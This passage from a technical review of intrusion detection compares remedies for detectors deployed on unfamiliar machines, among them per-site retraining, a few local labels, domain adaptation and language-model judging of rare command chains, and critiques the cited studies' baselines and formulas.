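The work also grows with the number of machines. A company that retrained a separate model for each of 5,000 computers once a month would have to complete about 167 training runs a day. For training host detectors in the PIDSMaker framework, Bilot and colleagues recommend at least 100 GB of memory for the smallest datasets and 500 GB for the largest. They also recommend repeating experiments, with five runs as the default, because results vary between runs. Sharing a model among similarly configured machines would reduce the work, but the model might miss what is peculiar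 to one of them.

A more serious danger is that an attacker may already be present, as researchers found on a real computer in the case described earlier. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK* that an attacker could also exploit regular updates by performing slightly suspicious actions, slowly enough to avoid an alert, until the detector's record of benign behaviour includes them. They recommend updating this record only in a trusted environment, but this is difficult because the most useful recordings come from machines in everyday use.

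#### Updating with a few local labels

A developer can also start with a detector trained elsewhere and correct it with a few labelled local events. The developer can add these events to the training data, continue training the model on them, or use them only to reset the threshold.

Labels on false alarms are the easiest to obtain. When an analyst marks the alarms triggered by the drawing program as harmless, the developer gets examples of the behaviour that was missing. But these labels can't correct missed attacks, because analysts only see what the detector has flagged. Labelling random events would avoid that bias but rarely find an attack. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, 500 random events have a 39% chance of including at least one.

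Bilot and colleagues suggest that future work on host detectors explore using a few attack labels in training. For network traffic, ConCap can provide such labels without waiting for a real attack. The Hydra experiment shows that new attack examples can help, but Beltiukov and colleagues used as much Hydra traffic as Patator traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough.

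### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from one network and unlabelled data from another. It suits a branch office that can record its traffic but has nobody to label it. Researchers at Yanshan University and the University of Sunderland developed a method that also deals with class imbalance. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *A Domain Adaptation Network Intrusion Detection Algorithm based on Class-Balanced Knowledge Transfer*, proceed as follows, here with the head office as the labelled network:

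1. Balance the head office data with a GAN that has separate generators for benign and attack flows.
2. Train a classifier on the result. An extra term in the loss is meant to keep generated flows of the two classes from overlapping.
3. Apply the classifier to the branch's flows and keep the labels it assigns with enough confidence. These are called pseudo-labels.
4. Train a second network to represent flows from both offices in the same way, and a new classifier to separate attacks from benign traffic in that representation.

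The fourth step combines three kinds of alignment. The first trains a discriminator to predict which office a flow came from, and changes the representation until the discriminator can't. The second makes the features of each class depend on one another in the same way at both offices. The third compares the positions of the class prototypes, which are weighted averages of each class.

The published formula for the third term always equals zero, so the term has no effect. The formula averages the difference between every pair of prototypes in both directions, so attack minus benign cancels benign minus attack. The researchers' code may use a different formula.

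Wang and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of datasets and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Version | UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | NSL-KDD to Bot-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 55.3% | 58.7% |
| With balancing and pseudo-labels | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| With the other alignment terms | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Complete method | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| Best of eight earlier methods | 79.0% | 75.7% |

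The version in the second row uses both balancing and the pseudo-labels, which bring in information from the new network. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 31-point F1 gain on TON_IoT came from balancing.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't report what share of their test data is attacks. In the version of TON_IoT used by Hossain and colleagues, 78% of records are attacks, so flagging every record as an attack would give an F1 of 87.6%, only two points below the complete method's score. In the full Bot-IoT dataset, doing the same would give an F1 of over 99.9%. For Bot-IoT, Wang and colleagues must have changed the class proportions or calculated F1 differently, or their method did worse than flagging everything.

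#### When alignment can go wrong

Aligning data from two networks can do harm if their attack shares differ. Suppose the head office's data is balanced so that half of its flows are attacks, while attacks make up 0.1% of the branch's traffic. If training makes the two sets completely indistinguishable to the model, about half of the branch's flows must look like the head office's attacks. Even if these include every real attack, only 0.2% of the resulting alerts would be correct.

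The method keeps only confident pseudo-labels to limit such errors. Its confidence threshold varies between 0.3 and 0.7 and is lower for classes with few accepted flows. With two classes, however, the more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so any threshold below 0.5 accepts every flow.

Domain adaptation can also fail on new programs. If the drawing program's uploads resemble data theft seen at the head office, the first classifier may confidently label them as attacks, and the alignment then reinforces the mistake. Domain adaptation is better suited to familiar behaviour that looks somewhat different on a new network.

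### Judging unfamiliar commands with a language model

A pretrained language model may have information about a program that appears in no local recording. Suppose a database server runs `vacuumdb` for the first time. A detector that relies on a list of familiar names would flag it. A language model may have learned from software manuals that `vacuumdb` is a maintenance tool for PostgreSQL databases, and could accept it if the usual night-time scheduler started it. The model could still flag a program of the same name if an email attachment had started it from a temporary folder.

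OMNISEC, the detector that Cheng and colleagues built, combines this kind of knowledge with local records:

1. It stores the file paths and event frequencies from a machine's benign activity, along with attack sequences extracted from published threat reports.
2. It selects nodes whose paths differ from the stored ones. Most of these are absent from the benign records.
3. For each selected node, it finds the rarest chains of events that pass through it.
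4. It retrieves the most similar benign and malicious chains and gives them to a language model, together with the suspicious chain, for a decision.
5. It applies rules to connect the flagged nodes and keeps those that fit together as an attack.

In the third step, OMNISEC measures rarity by giving each event a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the program performs that action and how active the two nodes are. The rarity of a chain is −log₂ of the product of its scores. Three events with scores of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have a rarity of about 20, while three with scores of 0.5 have a rarity of 3. This selection reduces how many events go to the language model, since a single machine can produce millions a day, too many to submit one by one.

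Cheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by current standards, and tested OMNISEC on six attack scenarios from the DARPA recordings.

| Scenario | Attack nodes caught | False alarms | Benign nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS E3, first | 74 of 75 | 0 | 55,956 |
| CADETS E3, second | 71 of 80 | 2 | 55,952 |
| THEIA E3, first | 56 of 57 | 0 | 112,223 |
| THEIA E3, second | 60 of 65 | 0 | 53,982 |
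| CADETS E5 | 8 of 11 | 0 | 528,201 |
| THEIA E5 | 31 of 33 | 13 | 157,405 |

OMNISEC raised 15 false alarms among about 964,000 benign nodes. Of these, the 13 on THEIA E5 came from rare events connected to a malicious `sshd` process, so an analyst investigating that process would have found them anyway.

The results are excellent but are weak evidence of performance on new machines. The benign records describe the machine under test, and its users were scripted. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included information about the public DARPA data. None of the paper's four research questions separates the language model's contribution from that of the surrounding filters and rules.

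#### General knowledge without a local baseline

*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* found that when a language model had no baseline of normal behaviour from the target environment, its reports included unsupported claims that routine deployment activity was an attack. Installing software often involves downloading files, changing permissions and starting services, which attackers also do. A model can use general knowledge to identify what each step does, but it needs local records to determine whether the company routinely installs software that way.

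Landauer and colleagues tested how well a model interprets logs without any examples. For each of 198 attack steps, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 up to ten randomly chosen lines from each log and asked it to rank the ten most likely techniques. For about a third of the steps, a correct technique was almost always first or second, and for another third it was usually in the top ten. In one successful case, the model identified an exploited web application from log lines showing that the web server's account had opened a shell to look for Python just after a web request.

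This test can't measure false alarms, because it contains no benign activity. The prompt also stated that the logs came from running an attack technique, which could have influenced whether the model judged the activity malicious. Some log lines even included technique numbers, apparently from the rules that recorded them, although the numbers were not always correct.

### Can wider coverage hide attacks?

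The main objection to broader benign data is that it may include actions that attackers also take. On the isolated Windows machine described earlier, for instance, Kairos missed more of the attack after training on data from a user who often downloaded files.

Suppose that half of all attacks involve a download, but only 0.1% of benign sessions on a quiet machine do. A download is then 500 times as common in attacks as in benign sessions. If broader training data raises the share of benign sessions with a download to 20%, this likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and a download alone is almost no evidence of an attack.

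Context can restore the difference. If x is an action and c is its context, such as who performed it or what happened next, then

R(x and c) = R(x) × P(c | x, attack) / P(c | x, benign)

Suppose that, in sessions with a download, the program that downloaded the file then opens a command shell in 40% of attacks but only 0.1% of benign sessions. The second factor is 400, so the combined ratio is 2.5 × 400 = 1,000, higher than for a download alone on the quiet machine. Similarly, Landauer and colleagues note that administrators and attackers both use `chmod`, which changes file permissions, to make scripts executable, so a detector has to consider the file, the user and the time. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a program sends data to an unfamiliar address, and this is an attack if the address belongs to a known attacker but harmless if it belongs to a business partner.

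*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) applied several general-purpose detectors to 11 days of CADETS data with three attacks, and the results suggest how much context can help.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, judged separately for each entity | 3 of 3 | 51,000 |
| Short sequences of events | 2 of 3 | 15,000 |
| Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector | 2 of 3 | 669 |
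| Risk passed along the links of the graph | 3 of 3 | 109 |
| Rarity-weighted versions | 0 of 3 | 12–20 |

Judging novelty separately for each entity caught every attack but raised about 470 times as many false alarms as the method that used links between events. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using those links, because the methods differ in other ways. The paper acknowledges that even 109 false alarms a day is too many for one machine. At that rate, 5,000 machines would produce 545,000 a day.

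Context also creates a coverage problem. If 200 programs can each be started by any of 50 others, there are 10,000 combinations, and most will be rare or missing in any recording. The list of full command lines described earlier had the same weakness. A detector therefore has to recognise when contexts are similar, and a language model could help most with this. But an intruder who uses a stolen password and an administrator's usual tools may leave the same context as the administrator.

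### Comparing the remedies

The table lists these remedies alongside the earlier ones. For the methods that use data from the new site, "unseen" means only that the original training data came from elsewhere.

| Remedy | Meanings of imbalance it can address | What it needs | Tested in an unseen environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class resampling or weights | Attack rarity, attack-type imbalance | Class labels | Yes. Balancing barely changed F1 for Beltiukov and colleagues |
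| Behaviour-group weights | Within-class imbalance | Program names and their shares at the new site | No intrusion test found |
| Synthetic data from existing recordings | Attack rarity, attack-type imbalance, perhaps within-class imbalance | Enough real examples to learn from | Only in combination with other methods |
| Collection guided by inspection | Within-class imbalance, coverage gaps | A controllable network and expert judgement | Yes. F1 of 0.92–0.95, for one attack type |
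| New attack recordings | Attack rarity, attack-type imbalance, coverage gaps among attacks | Attack scripts and an isolated network | Little evidence. Landauer and colleagues did not test a trained detector |
| Labels for unusual benign events | Measures within-class imbalance without reducing it | Maintenance records or expert labels | Not applicable, since it is a way of testing |
| Training at each site | Within-class imbalance, benign coverage gaps | Clean local recordings and regular retraining | Not applicable, since the site supplies the training data |
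| A few local labels | Coverage gaps, mostly benign ones | An analyst's time | No direct test found |
| Domain adaptation | Attack rarity, together with changes in familiar behaviour | Unlabelled data from the new site | Yes, but the scores of Wang and colleagues lack a clear baseline |
| Language model with local records | Coverage gaps | Readable names and commands, benign local records | No. Cheng and colleagues used records from the machines under test |
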